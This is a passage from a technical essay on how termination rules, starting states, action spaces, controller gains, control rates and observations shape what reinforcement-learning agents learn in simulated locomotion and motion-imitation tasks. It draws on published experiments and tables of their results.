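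That deletion may account for most of the improvement over the true reward. On the random Hopper data, ATAC lasted 79 steps with the true reward and 714 with zero reward. With the true reward and the falls deleted, it lasted 567 steps, and the difference between 567 and 714 is within the uncertainty of these averages.

With zero reward, deleting the falls cut another algorithm's score on the medium walker data from 81 to 2, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. That algorithm, CQL, also scored 2 with the true reward and the falls deleted, so the wrong reward doesn't explain its collapse there. Li and colleagues suspect that CQL's value estimates become unstable when no episode terminates. If they are right, termination was helping the numerical method as well as expressing a goal.

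Li and colleagues also used the true reward to tune four of the five algorithms, trying up to four settings on each dataset and keeping the one with the best true score. Agents trained with every reward set to zero therefore benefited from some selection on the true reward, although the final results came from new seeds.

### Is it termination or good data?

The HalfCheetah task is a partial control because its episodes never end early. Li and colleagues found that agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better on it than the recorded behaviour or a policy trained to imitate that behaviour. On medium data, CQL scored 57 with the true reward and about 43 with each of the wrong ones. On random data, it scored 31 with the true reward and close to zero without it.

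Termination isn't sufficient either. Some Hopper recordings mix many policies, so they contain many ways of staying up. Agents trained on these recordings with wrong rewards generally scored worse than agents trained with the true reward, although ATAC agents still stayed up for more than 900 steps. As with Kostrikov and colleagues' constant reward, agents could learn to stay up without help from the reward, but not to hop well.

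With expert recordings, a simpler explanation is that the agent copies the recorded behaviour. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had already found that the reward hardly matters on many offline benchmarks, and they attribute much of this to the similarity between offline algorithms and behavioural cloning. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an earlier version, gives the same reason. Shin and colleagues prove that one algorithm, AWR, becomes behavioural cloning when every reward is zero. They also trained AWR with every reward set to the dataset's average.

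| Recordings | True reward | Constant average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 123 | 130 | 29 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 623 | 616 | 587 |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
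| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 670 | 402 | 561 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 |

In the HalfCheetah rows, AWR kept 95% of its score on medium data with zero reward, even though the environment has no early termination. Copying alone can therefore preserve most of the score, so an offline result like this is not by itself evidence that termination encodes intent.

The difference between the last two columns is more informative. Both rewards are the same at every step, but when a fall ends the episode, a positive constant rewards staying up longer and zero does not. The constant did better than zero on all five Hopper datasets, and on HalfCheetah it did better on three and worse on two. A survival bonus would produce this pattern, but each number averages only three training runs, and some of the gaps are small enough to be noise.

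### Adding or removing the rule on purpose

Li and colleagues also created the effect deliberately in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. Episodes in Meta-World normally last 500 steps, whether or not the arm succeeds. The researchers changed 15 of the tasks so that success ended the episode, then recorded 110 attempts at each. With the wrong rewards, two of the most pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, generally matched or beat behavioural cloning, and they beat it clearly on some tasks, such as pushing an object.

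In these recordings, success leads to an absorbing state where the agent can stay forever, while a failed attempt ends after 500 steps, so a pessimistic agent prefers success. Li and colleagues note that the recordings would generally lack this bias without the new rule, but they don't report a run that tests this claim.

They recommend that researchers train offline algorithms with wrong rewards as a routine check, and they propose a number for the result:

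estimated bias = J* / (J* − J_worst)

J* is the best achievable score, and J_worst is the lowest score obtained with zero, random or negated rewards. If J* is 100 and J_worst is 80, the estimate is 5. If J_worst is 0, the estimate is 1. A high value means that the data and the algorithm already produce most of the behaviour, although the cause could be either a termination rule or a skilled demonstrator.

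Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions on a cart-pole and let every one run for 200 steps, even if the pole swung below the track or the cart left the screen. They learned rewards from comparisons between short clips and trained a separate policy for each preference. One policy kept the pole balanced and the cart in view for 111 of 200 steps on average, compared with 23 in the recordings. Another spun the pole clockwise for 128 steps, and a third spun it anticlockwise for 190. An ordinary balancing task would have ended each episode as soon as the pole tipped over, so the recordings would have contained no spinning to learn from.

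## Do starting states change the goal or only the search?

Shin and colleagues could train a policy that spins a pole because their recordings showed poles in every position. An agent that learns by acting also needs to experience a situation before it can learn what to do there. The termination rule prevents it from experiencing what follows a failure, and the reset distribution determines where each episode begins. Starting some episodes with the robot on the ground gives it practice at getting up. This may also change the goal, because getting up now counts towards the robot's average return.

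### The average over starting states

Let V_π(s) be the expected return of policy π from state s, and D(s) the probability that an episode starts in s. The agent maximises

η_D(π) = the sum, over all states s, of D(s) × V_π(s)

If 90% of episodes start with the robot standing and 10% with it lying down, the return from standing counts nine times as much.

Changing D doesn't necessarily change the goal. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, cite a well-known result about the standard mathematical model, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. In this model, some policy earns the highest possible return from every state. That policy is therefore best however D weights the states. For example, a robot on its back has the same best next move whether it started there or fell.

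If the agent can learn such a policy, the reset distribution affects only how soon it does so. But when every episode begins upright and a good hopper never falls, its behaviour on the ground has no effect on its return. A policy that would get up then earns the same return as one that would lie still, so maximising return doesn't require learning to get up. The same goes for swinging up a cart-pole that always starts upright. A single default pose, which Park and colleagues treat as the unshaped starting state, therefore leaves much of the robot's behaviour unspecified.

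Real policies are seldom best everywhere. The network may be too small, the observations may leave something out, or training may stop too soon. Suppose that training can produce only two policies:

- A earns 100 from standing and 0 from lying down.
- B earns 80 from either.

If a fraction p of episodes start on the ground, A earns 100(1 − p) on average and B earns 80, so B is better once p exceeds 20%. A third policy that earned 100 from standing and 80 from the ground would match or beat both at every p. Whether the starting states change the goal therefore depends partly on what the policy can represent. Kakade and Langford similarly warn that, within a restricted class of policies, the best one for one set of starting states may do badly from another.

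### Robots that start on the ground

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) came to the subject while testing how simple a policy can be. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, they trained linear policies, which compute each motor command as a weighted sum of the observations, on Gym's locomotion tasks. On Humanoid, a linear policy scored 6,440, compared with 6,482 for a published neural network.

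Despite the good scores, the two-legged walker walked well only from its usual start. A small push made it fall, and it couldn't get up. The swimmer couldn't turn back if someone changed its heading. Rajeswaran and colleagues blamed the benchmarks' narrow starting states and termination conditions, which they said were chosen "to shape the behavior".

They then redesigned the tasks so that the walker started some episodes face down, and the swimmer and the four-legged ant started facing random directions. They also removed every termination rule. A rule like the Gymnasium Hopper's height limit would immediately end any episode that started with the robot on the ground.

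Without termination, something else had to discourage the robot from staying down. The new reward for the hopper and the walker was

forward speed − 3 × (torso height − desired height)² − 0.1 × (sum of squared commands)

When Rajeswaran and colleagues widened the starting states, they also moved part of the specification from the old termination rule into the reward's height term. A torso one metre too low now reduces the reward by 3 points a step, as much as losing 3 metres per second of speed.

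The hopper learned to get up and then hop away. To test robustness, the researchers pushed hoppers and walkers for half a second, turned swimmers by up to 90 degrees, and measured how far they travelled afterwards. Agents trained from varied starts did best, although none had been pushed in training. The new tasks also had different rewards, body masses and motor strengths, so these results don't cleanly isolate the effect of the starting states.

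The redesigned walker task also gives some evidence of a trade-off like the one between A and B. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than those of richer policies. We'd expect this from a policy too simple to do both well, though the linear policy may just have been harder to train. The best-performing policy passed the observations through 500 fixed, random sine functions and then took a weighted sum. It did slightly better than a neural network, so learning both skills didn't require a large neural network.

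### Narrow and broad starts on four bodies

Reda and colleagues changed only the starting poses, so their comparison is cleaner. Their default environments draw each joint's starting angle from between −0.1 and 0.1. The broader versions draw it from between κ times the joint's lower limit and κ times its upper limit, so with κ = 1 a joint can start anywhere in its range. On each set of broad starts, the researchers tested policies trained on that set against policies trained on the default starts.

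| Body | κ in the test | Trained on the same broad starts | Trained on narrow starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.7 | 1,256 | 61 |
| Two-legged walker | 1 | 585 | 10 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 1,623 | 1,287 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 995 | 397 |
| Ant | 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 |

The narrowly trained walker scored 2,459 from its usual start but 199 from starting poses at κ = 0.5. A walker trained on those poses scored about nine times as much from them, which shows that much better behaviour was possible. The narrow starts had given the first walker little reason or opportunity to learn it.

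HalfCheetah lost no performance, which Reda and colleagues suggest is because stable bodies settle into similar positions after they drop to the ground, so the starting pose soon stops mattering. They say the same about the Ant, and it did learn almost as well from broad starts (3,139) as from narrow ones (3,422). But when tested from broad starts, the Ant trained on narrow starts scored only about half as much as the Ant trained on broad ones. The narrowly trained policy was therefore not robust to broad starts, even if stability made them easy to learn from.

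Broad starts also lowered the scores of policies trained on them. The walker trained and tested at κ = 1 scored 585, less than a quarter of its score with the default starts. Perhaps no policy could do well from many of those poses. Or perhaps the agent became a worse walker because it had to practise from so many different positions, which would be a trade-off like the one between A and B. Testing the broadly trained walker from the default pose would help distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison tests it only on broad starts.

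### Why starting states affect the search

Even if one policy is best from every state, the agent may never find it. Kakade and Langford give the example of a row of 50 states with the goal at the right end. Two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right. An agent that starts at the left end and acts at random takes more than 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. Until it gets there, it has no evidence about which policy changes would help. Starting some episodes near the goal would solve the problem.

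They also derived a limit on how much a poor choice of starting states can cost. Let D be the starting states by which we judge the policy, and μ the starting states used in training. Suppose training stops at a policy π that looks hard to improve: at the states π visits when it starts from μ, switching to the best action for one step would gain less than ε on average. Then

η_D(π*) − η_D(π) ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × the largest value, over all states s, of d*(s)/d(s)

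Here π* is the best policy, and returns are multiplied by 1 − γ to put them on the same scale as a single reward. The number d*(s) is the share of time that π* spends in state s when it starts from D, with later steps discounted, and d(s) is the same share for π when it starts from μ. The ratio is large if π* often visits a state that π rarely visits from μ.

For example, suppose the best policy spends 10% of its time in one mid-air position, and the agent spends 0.01% there. If no other state has a higher ratio, the ratio is 1,000, and with γ = 0.99 the agent could fall short of the best return by as much as 100,000ε. If enough episodes start in mid-air for the agent to spend 5% of its time there, the ratio falls to 2 and the maximum shortfall to 200ε. The actual shortfall may be much smaller than these worst cases.

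Changing D changes the goal, because it changes what counts as good performance. If we change μ but still judge the policy from D, we change only the conditions for learning, unless the policy is too limited to do well from both. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing μ using prior knowledge about which states a good policy visits, which a recording of somebody performing the task provides.

### Starting in the middle of a backflip

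Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, used recordings in this way to teach simulated characters to walk, dance, kick and flip. Each skill came from a short clip, usually half a second to five seconds of human motion capture. Without an additional task, the reward on each step was

0.65 × pose + 0.1 × joint velocity + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.1 × centre of mass

Each term is 1 when the character matches the clip exactly and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The policy's actions are PD targets, which it updates 30 times a second. Its observations include the current position in the clip.

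Starting every episode at the beginning of a backflip makes the skill hard to learn. The character can't practise landing until it has learned to jump and rotate, and jumping with a bad landing earns less reward than not jumping. It also can't discover that being upside down in mid-air earns a high reward until it gets there, which takes a carefully coordinated take-off.

The solution was reference state initialization, which starts each episode at a random moment in the clip, so the character may begin in mid-air, already rotating. This is easy in a simulator, but Peng and colleagues note that it is hard with a physical robot.

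They also used early termination, ending the episode if a body part such as the torso or head touched the ground. This rule penalizes falling and also keeps the training data useful. Without it, the early data would mostly show a fallen character struggling on the floor, and much of the network's capacity would go into modelling those states.

The researchers removed the parts one at a time to see how much each mattered. The scores below run from 0, the lowest possible return, to 1, the highest.

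| Skill | Random starts from the clip, no early termination | Fixed start, with early termination | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| Spinkick | 0.358 | 0.858 | 0.848 |
| Sideflip | 0.355 | 0.717 | 0.823 |
| Backflip | 0.379 | 0.730 | 0.791 |

All the tests began from a fixed state with early termination switched off, so every policy faced the same conditions. Peng and colleagues say they saw consistent behaviour across several runs, but most of the numbers come from a single training run, so a gap of 0.01, as for the spinkick, could easily be noise.

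Without early termination, characters learning the harder skills could fall over and mime the motion on the ground. Much of the reward depends on the joints, and a character can move its arms and legs in roughly the right way on its back. Early termination probably didn't change which behaviour was best for the flips, because the reward is never negative and a clean flip never brings the head or torso to the ground. The backflip policy trained with early termination also scored twice as much as the one trained without it, even though the test didn't use the rule.

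The same ban on touching the ground with the head or torso would rule out rolling and spinning on the head, which the characters also learned. The designer has to choose the forbidden contacts to suit the skill.

Without random starts, the character never learned to backflip. It made a small hop backwards and stayed upright, yet the score in the table fell only from 0.791 to 0.730. In the main results, where tests used random starts and early termination, a backflip policy trained with both scored 0.729, almost the same as the hop. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether the character flipped.

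From the same fixed start, the policy that could flip scored higher than the one that hopped, so hopping wasn't the best behaviour available. This suggests the objective already favoured flipping and the random starts helped the agent find it. For walking, neither part made much difference.

### When recorded starts don't help

In *DiffMimic*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained characters to copy the same kinds of motion with a different method. Their simulator can calculate how a small change in each command would change the motion, so the algorithm can reduce the distance from the recording directly. Episodes normally started at the first frame. In a technique called demonstration replay, if the character strayed too far from the recording, the simulator returned it to the recorded motion and the episode continued. Without demonstration replay, a character learning to backflip bent down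 and propped itself up on its arms.

With random starts added, this method needed 3.8 million simulated training steps instead of 14.9 million to keep up a backflip routine for 20 seconds without falling. For walking, it needed 1.6 million instead of 7.9 million. But when Ren and colleagues tried random starts without demonstration replay, training on the backflip failed to converge, with or without early termination.

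Random starts and early termination had been enough for Peng and colleagues, who used PPO. The benefit depends heavily on the algorithm, which is another sign that recorded starts mainly affect the search. Demonstration replay is also a kind of reset. It happens mid-episode and uses the recording each time the character drifts from it.

In one case, performance improved when researchers stopped using recorded starts. In *Learning Robot Manipulation from Cross-Morphology Demonstration*, Salhotra, Liu and Sukhatme (2023) taught a one-armed robot to fold cloth and hang it up to dry. They took demonstrations from a simulated agent with two grippers and converted them into movements for one. The converted demonstrations were worse, averaging 0.50 on the hanging task, compared with 0.74 for the two-handed originals.

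When Salhotra and colleagues turned off both recorded starts and a reward for matching the demonstrations, final performance rose by around 10%. Because they turned both off together, we don't know how much of the gain came from the starts. They explain that recorded starts help when a beginner can't reach important states, as in a roundhouse kick. The cloth tasks move slowly and take only three pick-and-place actions, so the robot can reach those states without help. Poor demonstrations may also do harm by making the robot practise in states a good policy would never visit.

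A recorded state can also be physically wrong. *InterMimic* (Xu, Ling and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated people to carry and handle objects, using hours of motion capture with inaccurate contacts and little detail of the hands. If the recording puts a hand slightly away from a box it should be holding, the box falls as soon as an episode starts from that state. *InterMimic* therefore corrects the recorded states in simulation before starting episodes from them, a step called Physical State Initialization.

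### Is a recorded start a demonstration?

Starting from a recorded state gives the agent positions and speeds on the way to success, which for a backflip are very hard to discover by trial and error. It provides no motor commands, so the agent still has to work out how to move. Peng and colleagues describe reference state initialization as "an additional channel" through which the agent gets information from the recording, alongside the reward, and in that sense it is a partial demonstration. Their reward was not simple, because it already compared the character with the recording.

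The point matters more when the reward doesn't depend on the recording. Suppose a designer gives one point for landing upright after a full turn in the air, and starts episodes at random moments in a recorded backflip. A frontflip would earn the same reward, but the agent would probably learn a backflip because it so often starts halfway through one. If the test always begins from standing, the recorded starts don't change any policy's test score, but they still influence which of several good behaviours the agent finds. Explaining the backflip by the one-line reward alone would leave out the effect of the recording.

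Peng and colleagues also trained characters without a recording. When the task was to throw a ball at a target, the character ran to the target with the ball instead. It succeeded in 93% of trials, compared with 75% for a character that also had to imitate a recorded baseball pitch. The recording clearly made the character throw. But training without a recording removes both the imitation reward and the source of recorded starts, so this experiment can't show whether the starts alone would have made it throw. Training a character with recorded starts and only the reward for hitting the target would test that.

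Rajeswaran and colleagues point out that in practical problems the researcher has to design both the starting states and the reward. They argue that we should treat each as either an assumption about the world or one of the "prescriptions about the required behavior". Starting a walker face down can be either, because real robots fall and their owners want them to get up. Starting a character upside down in mid-air, when every test begins with it standing, instead gives the agent part of the solution.

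## Which behaviours action limits and observations rule out

A character that starts in mid-air can still make only the movements its commands allow and react only to what it observes. The reward function ranks the behaviours that remain, so no reward can produce a behaviour that an action limit or a missing observation has ruled out.

### An action limit as an unlimited penalty

Suppose a robot needs 40 newton metres of torque at its knees for one step to jump a gap, and that jumping earns 10 points more than stopping at the edge, before any penalty. A penalty of 0.2 points for each newton metre above 30 subtracts 2 points, so jumping is still better. Once the penalty exceeds 1 point per newton metre, stopping is better. A large enough reward for jumping can outweigh any finite penalty, but if the action space caps torque at 30 newton metres, the robot can't make the jump whatever the reward.

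Limiting the actions is equivalent to maximising

J(π) − C(π)

over all policies, where J(π) is the return of policy π, and C(π) is 0 if the policy stays within the limits and infinite if it ever exceeds them. Early termination is a weaker restriction, because the price of a fall is finite and a fast enough lunge can still be worth it.

An action limit is harder to notice than a penalty. When an agent takes a penalised action, its reward drops, and the designer can see how often this happens. An action limit prevents the agent from ever trying the action, so the training record doesn't show what the agent could have achieved without the limit.

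A torque limit changes the best behaviour only if the best behaviour without the limit would exceed it. If a trained policy reaches the limit on many steps, the limit probably matters. If the policy never reaches it, that is weaker evidence that the limit doesn't matter, because a quite different gait might have needed more torque than the limit allows.

### PD control step by step

In the Gymnasium Hopper the actions are torques. Many controllers for legged robots use PD targets instead. Take one joint with a stiffness of 20 newton metres per radian, an action scale of 0.25 radians, and a default angle taken from a standing pose. Control then works as follows:

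1. The policy outputs a number a for the joint.
2. The program turns it into a target angle: target = default + 0.25 × a.
3. The controller computes a torque: torque = 20 × (target − angle) − k_d × (joint speed).
4. The motor applies the torque, and the controller repeats step 3 several times before the policy acts again.

The controller behaves like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target. The damping term, with gain k_d, resists movement. This table gives the torque in newton metres when the joint is at rest:

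| Joint angle, relative to the default | Action −1 | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 rad | −7 | −2 | 3 |
| 0.25 rad | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.5 rad | −15 | −10 | −5 |

An action of 0 holds the stance. If a push moves the joint 0.1 radians away, the spring pushes back with 2 newton metres even though the action stays at 0. The robot sags a little under its weight, since a load of 3 newton metres bends the joint by 0.15 radians before the spring balances it.

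An untrained network usually outputs numbers near zero. If those numbers are PD targets, the robot more or less stands, but if they are torques, its joints are limp and it collapses. By choosing PD targets, the designer has therefore given the robot a standing pose before training begins, much as a one-frame recording would.

The last two rows of the table show what the robot can't do. Once the joint is 0.25 radians from its default, no action between −1 and 1 makes the motor push it further out, though momentum or contact with the ground still can. At the default angle, the motor never produces more than 5 newton metres, even if it is rated for 30.

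These limits are strict only if the program clips actions to the range from −1 to 1. Without clipping, an action of 4 multiplied by the 0.25 action scale sets a target one radian away. The scale then guides the robot's search by making such movements rare early in training, but it doesn't rule them out.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) uses settings close to this example. Its four-legged robots have a stiffness of 20, a damping of 0.5 and an action scale of 0.3, so an action of 1 gives 6 newton metres at the standing pose. Its humanoids have a stiffness of 60 and an action scale of 0.75, so the same action gives 45 newton metres. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) uses an action scale of 0.2 for the Go1, a four-legged robot, and says that small movements around the standing pose give the robot "an initial stability during training".

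*Torque-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning* (2023) reports the first successful transfer of a torque-based policy from simulation to a real human-sized biped, so policies can control real robots without PD targets.

### Torques, muscles and targets compared

In *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, Peng and van de Panne (2016) compared four kinds of action: torques, target joint speeds, PD targets and muscle activations. They trained a two-legged figure, a raptor and a dog, all moving in a vertical plane, to imitate seven reference motions. The reward for a given state did not depend on the kind of action. The scores below are returns scaled so that 0 is the lowest possible and 1 the highest.

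| Motion | Torque | Target speed | PD target | Muscle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped, walk | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Biped, march | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Biped, run | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Raptor, run (simulated reference) | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Raptor, run (hand-made reference) | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Dog, bound | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Dog, rear up | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

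PD targets were best or close to best on every motion, and torques were among the worst. The gap was small for the biped's run and large for the raptor and the dog, which have more joints. Learning was also fastest with PD targets on five of the seven motions according to the text, and on six according to the published figures.

These gains required more actuator settings. The dog's torque controller needed none, while its PD controller needed 40, which Peng and van de Panne chose by hand. Its muscle model had 282, and a search for good values took about 50 hours for each character and motion. The muscle policies produced more natural motion, a quality that the reward captured poorly.

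A torque policy that observes the joints and acts often enough could compute the spring's torque itself, so the low scores don't show that torque control rules out good movement. But the policy has to learn this computation, while a PD controller does it from the start. PD targets helped even though they restrict the agent more, which suggests that they made good policies easier to find.

Reda and colleagues got partly contrary results on tasks with no motion to imitate. PD targets often produced faster progress early on, but sometimes led to a lower final reward than torques. Because PD targets make standing easy, a policy can get stuck outputting the same target forever, holding a static pose and collecting the survival bonus on every step. This problem affected the two-legged walker most. To overcome it, the researchers first trained the walker from more varied starting poses for 180,000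 interactions, then returned it to the usual start.

They suggest the difference arises partly because, in imitation, the recording already provides a good target at each moment and the policy only has to adjust it. The other reason they suggest is that the benchmarks' rewards and starting states were designed for torque control. If they are right, no action space is best for every task, and a designer who changes the actions may have to change the starting states as well.

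### Do controller gains limit behaviour or only learning?

Park and colleagues describe low-level controllers as restricting the policy to "a strict subset" of the possible torque commands. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), two of whom co-wrote that work, later argued in *Tune to Learn* that a PD controller's gains (its stiffness and damping) affect how easily a policy learns a behaviour but don't determine which behaviours it can achieve, because the policy can change its targets in response to what it observes.

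One policy learned to hold a pose firmly with a soft controller, because the arm was pushed at random during training and the reward fell steeply with distance from the pose. Another learned to yield to pushes with a stiff controller, because its reward allowed larger deviations and penalised sudden changes of command. In both cases, the reward affected how stiffly the arm behaved more than the controller gains did.

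Bronars and colleagues then tried four extreme combinations of stiffness and damping on seven tasks, including a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to walk at a commanded velocity. Reinforcement learning found a policy with at least 99% success in every case. For the G1 with low stiffness and low damping, though, they found only one set of training settings that worked.

Jammot and Özdil (2026), in *ImpedanceMimic*, reach a more restrictive conclusion. They trained simulated bodies to reproduce people's movements together with the forces between their feet and the ground. If the policy can shift a target by at most α, the torque available at the reference pose is at most α × stiffness. The stiffness must therefore satisfy

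stiffness ≥ (largest torque the movement needs at that pose) / α

With α = 0.25 and a movement that needs 15 newton metres of torque, the stiffness must be at least 60. Below that value, the joint can generate enough torque only by lagging behind the recorded motion, so either the motion or the force is less accurate.

The two findings are compatible because Bronars and colleagues readjusted the action scale for every pair of gains. A stiffness of 5 with a scale of 1 gives the same torque at the default pose, 5 newton metres, as a stiffness of 20 with a scale of 0.25. Low stiffness limits the available torque when the designer also fixes a small action scale. Stiffness still affects how the joint responds between two decisions, whatever the scale.

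Jammot and Özdil tested their argument with data from 129 people doing six kinds of activity. One policy could change its gains from moment to moment, and another had fixed gains. The correlation in each row is between the simulated vertical force under each foot and the force measured by plates in the floor.

| Action space | Joint-angle error | Force correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PD, gains set by the policy | 2.28° | 0.80 |
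| PD, fixed gains | 2.91° | 0.73 |
| PD, fixed gains, stiffness doubled | 2.53° | 0.72 |
| Torque | 4.48° | 0.82 |
| Muscle | 7.18° | 0.77 |

During running, the fixed stiffness was too low on up to half of the steps in which the knee or ankle carried load. But doubling it didn't improve the force correlation, so low stiffness can't explain most of the gap. Jammot and Özdil attribute part of the gap to postures with both feet on the ground, in which many ways of sharing the load can produce the same motion. A policy with fixed gains can shift load only by moving the targets it also needs to hold the pose.

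The torque policy matched the forces well but had almost twice the joint-angle error of the policy that set its own gains. Letting the torque policy act five times as often, at every simulator step, left its error almost unchanged at 4.55°. This result supports Peng and van de Panne's view that the difficulty is in learning the feedback.

### Control frequency and smoothing

A policy that acts 15 times a second can change its command only once every 67 milliseconds, so it can't switch a command back and forth more than 7.5 times a second. If balance requires a quicker correction, the low-level controller has to make it or the robot falls.

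Peng and van de Panne trained separate policies that made 15, 30, 60 or 120 decisions a second. At low rates, performance fell fastest for policies that output torques, which stay constant until the next decision. It fell less for policies that output PD targets or target speeds, because their controllers keep adjusting the torque between decisions.

Reda and colleagues lowered the control frequency by repeating each action for several steps. The hopper and the two-legged walker did best with no repetition. The four-legged Ant did best when each action lasted two steps, and the humanoid did best with three or four. HalfCheetah was not very sensitive to the change. Slower control can therefore help, even though it rules out some behaviours.

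The cause is hard to identify because repeating actions changes more than reaction time. The agent also updated its networks less often per simulated second. If the discount factor stayed at 0.99 per decision, repeating each action four times also made the agent's effective horizon four times as long in simulated time.

Slower control can prevent rapid vibration on real hardware. When Bronars and colleagues moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm, the arm vibrated rapidly in 21.8% of trials at 100 decisions a second and 5.0% at 10, across all gains. They suggest that at the lower rate the joints settle before the next command, so the policy has less opportunity to react to readings that never occurred in simulation.

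Smoothing has a similar effect. Park and colleagues reproduce the code for a simulated robot hand that averages each new target with the previous one:

target = α × (new target) + (1 − α) × (previous target)

With α = 0.2, the filter's output moves 20% of the remaining distance toward a steady command on each decision, covering 59% of the total distance after four. A command that flips between +1 and −1 on every decision shrinks to about ±0.11. The filter therefore removes most rapid shaking while letting smooth movements through, and it might have suppressed the high-frequency tapping that Fu and colleagues saw when they removed their energy term.

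A designer can instead discourage shaking through the reward. Menlo's *Reward Design*, the company's documentation for its two-legged robot Asimov, lists a penalty with weight 1 on changes in action. Asimov can still move suddenly if avoiding a fall outweighs the penalty, whereas a filter on its commands would prevent sudden movements even then.

Too much smoothing can make torques jerkier. Jammot and Özdil made stiffness and damping lag behind the policy's commands. A time constant of up to 50 milliseconds did no harm, but one of 200 milliseconds tripled the jerkiness of the torques, because stiffness and damping changed too late for each footfall.

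### Training with weak and strong motors

*Learning locomotion* (Abdolhosseini, 2019) studied how strong a simulated character should be. According to Reda and colleagues, Abdolhosseini multiplied the default torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6 and trained policies with PPO. Higher limits gave higher rewards. As the limits fell, the agent got stuck in poor solutions more often, and below a certain factor it didn't learn to walk.

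A character may score badly because it is too weak to walk or because it has not learned how. Abdolhosseini's curriculum helps to separate these explanations. Training with realistic limits from the start could hurt performance, but introducing them gradually produced more realistic movement without that loss. The character was therefore strong enough to walk well within the realistic limits, and imposing them from the start had mainly made walking harder to learn. If the limits were lowered far enough, walking would become physically impossible and no curriculum would help.

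High limits have the opposite problem. Reda and colleagues warn that very strong characters tend to move unnaturally.

### What a policy can't observe

A policy is a function of its observations. If two states s₁ and s₂ produce the same observation, a policy without memory must respond to both in the same way:

if o(s₁) = o(s₂), then π(a | s₁) = π(a | s₂) for every action a

If the observations leave out what distinguishes two states, s₁ and s₂, the robot can't choose one movement in s₁ and a different one in s₂. Each movement is still available to it, whereas an action limit removes some movements entirely. The Gymnasium Hopper, for example, can't vary its gait according to its position on the track because it doesn't observe that position.

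Limiting what a robot can observe can change its best gait even on firm ground. Suppose two robots have the same reward function, under which a fast gait earns 3 points a step on firm ground and 0 on ice, while a careful gait earns 2 on both. The robot that can detect ice uses the fast gait on firm ground and the careful gait on ice. The robot that can't detect ice must choose one gait for the whole course. If ice covers more than a third of the steps, it earns more by using the careful gait everywhere, including on firm ground.

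A robot can sometimes infer what a missing sensor would have measured. A slipping foot changes the joint speeds, for example, so a robot might detect the ice from those. Humanoids normally use an inertial sensor to measure how the body tilts and turns. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) reports a real humanoid that walks and recovers from pushes using a policy that receives only joint measurements. The researchers also trained a separate network to estimate tilt and body velocity from the same measurements.

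Training can use information that the finished robot will lack. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, the network that estimates future reward receives the trunk's forward speed, the trunk's height and the state of the feet, but the policy doesn't. The extra information may improve learning, but the policy can't respond directly to anything missing from its own observations.

### Tests of phase, joint positions and contacts

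Reda and colleagues changed three parts of the observations in their locomotion tasks.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Added a phase clock | Hopper learned faster but ended at a similar score; no improvement for HalfCheetah |
| Added the joints' positions in space | Humanoid learned faster but ended at the same score; negligible effect for the two-legged walker |
| Removed signals for ground contact | Ant ended with a lower score; no effect on the final score of Hopper, the walker or HalfCheetah |

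The positions are redundant because the policy could calculate them from the joint angles, so adding them can't change which behaviour is best. The humanoid's results fit that. The Ant has six points of contact with the ground, more than the other bodies, which may be why it did worse without the contact signals.

*Acrobotics* (2025) supports the idea that foot-contact inputs matter more on harder tasks. In its experiments, a four-legged robot trained on a parkour course with one input at a time replaced by zeros. Removing the foot contacts had a statistically significant effect, but the largest losses came from removing the body's velocity, the joint positions or the previous action.

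A phase clock is a number that runs through the same cycle every T seconds, whatever the robot is doing. The policy usually receives it as sin(2πt/T) and cos(2πt/T). *Architecture Is All You Need* (2025), on humanoid walking, uses a clock with a period of 0.8, presumably seconds, which suggests one full stride per cycle. The clock doesn't impose that rhythm, because the network can ignore it. To prevent this, Reda and colleagues fed the clock into every layer of their networks, but found little benefit.

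Observing the time matters more when the reward depends on it. In an imitation task, the same pose may earn a high reward at one moment and a low one half a second later, so the policy needs to know which part of the recording to match. Peng and van de Panne gave the policy this information by including the reference pose in its observations, and found that a single phase number gave similar results.

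Menlo gives Asimov no gait clock because the robot's proportions differ from those of the robots others designed such clocks for, its ankles have a limited range, and Menlo wanted the policy to find a gait that suits the hardware. Copying another robot's rhythm would have added one more design preference that isn't written in the reward.

### Limits from hardware, simulators and preferences

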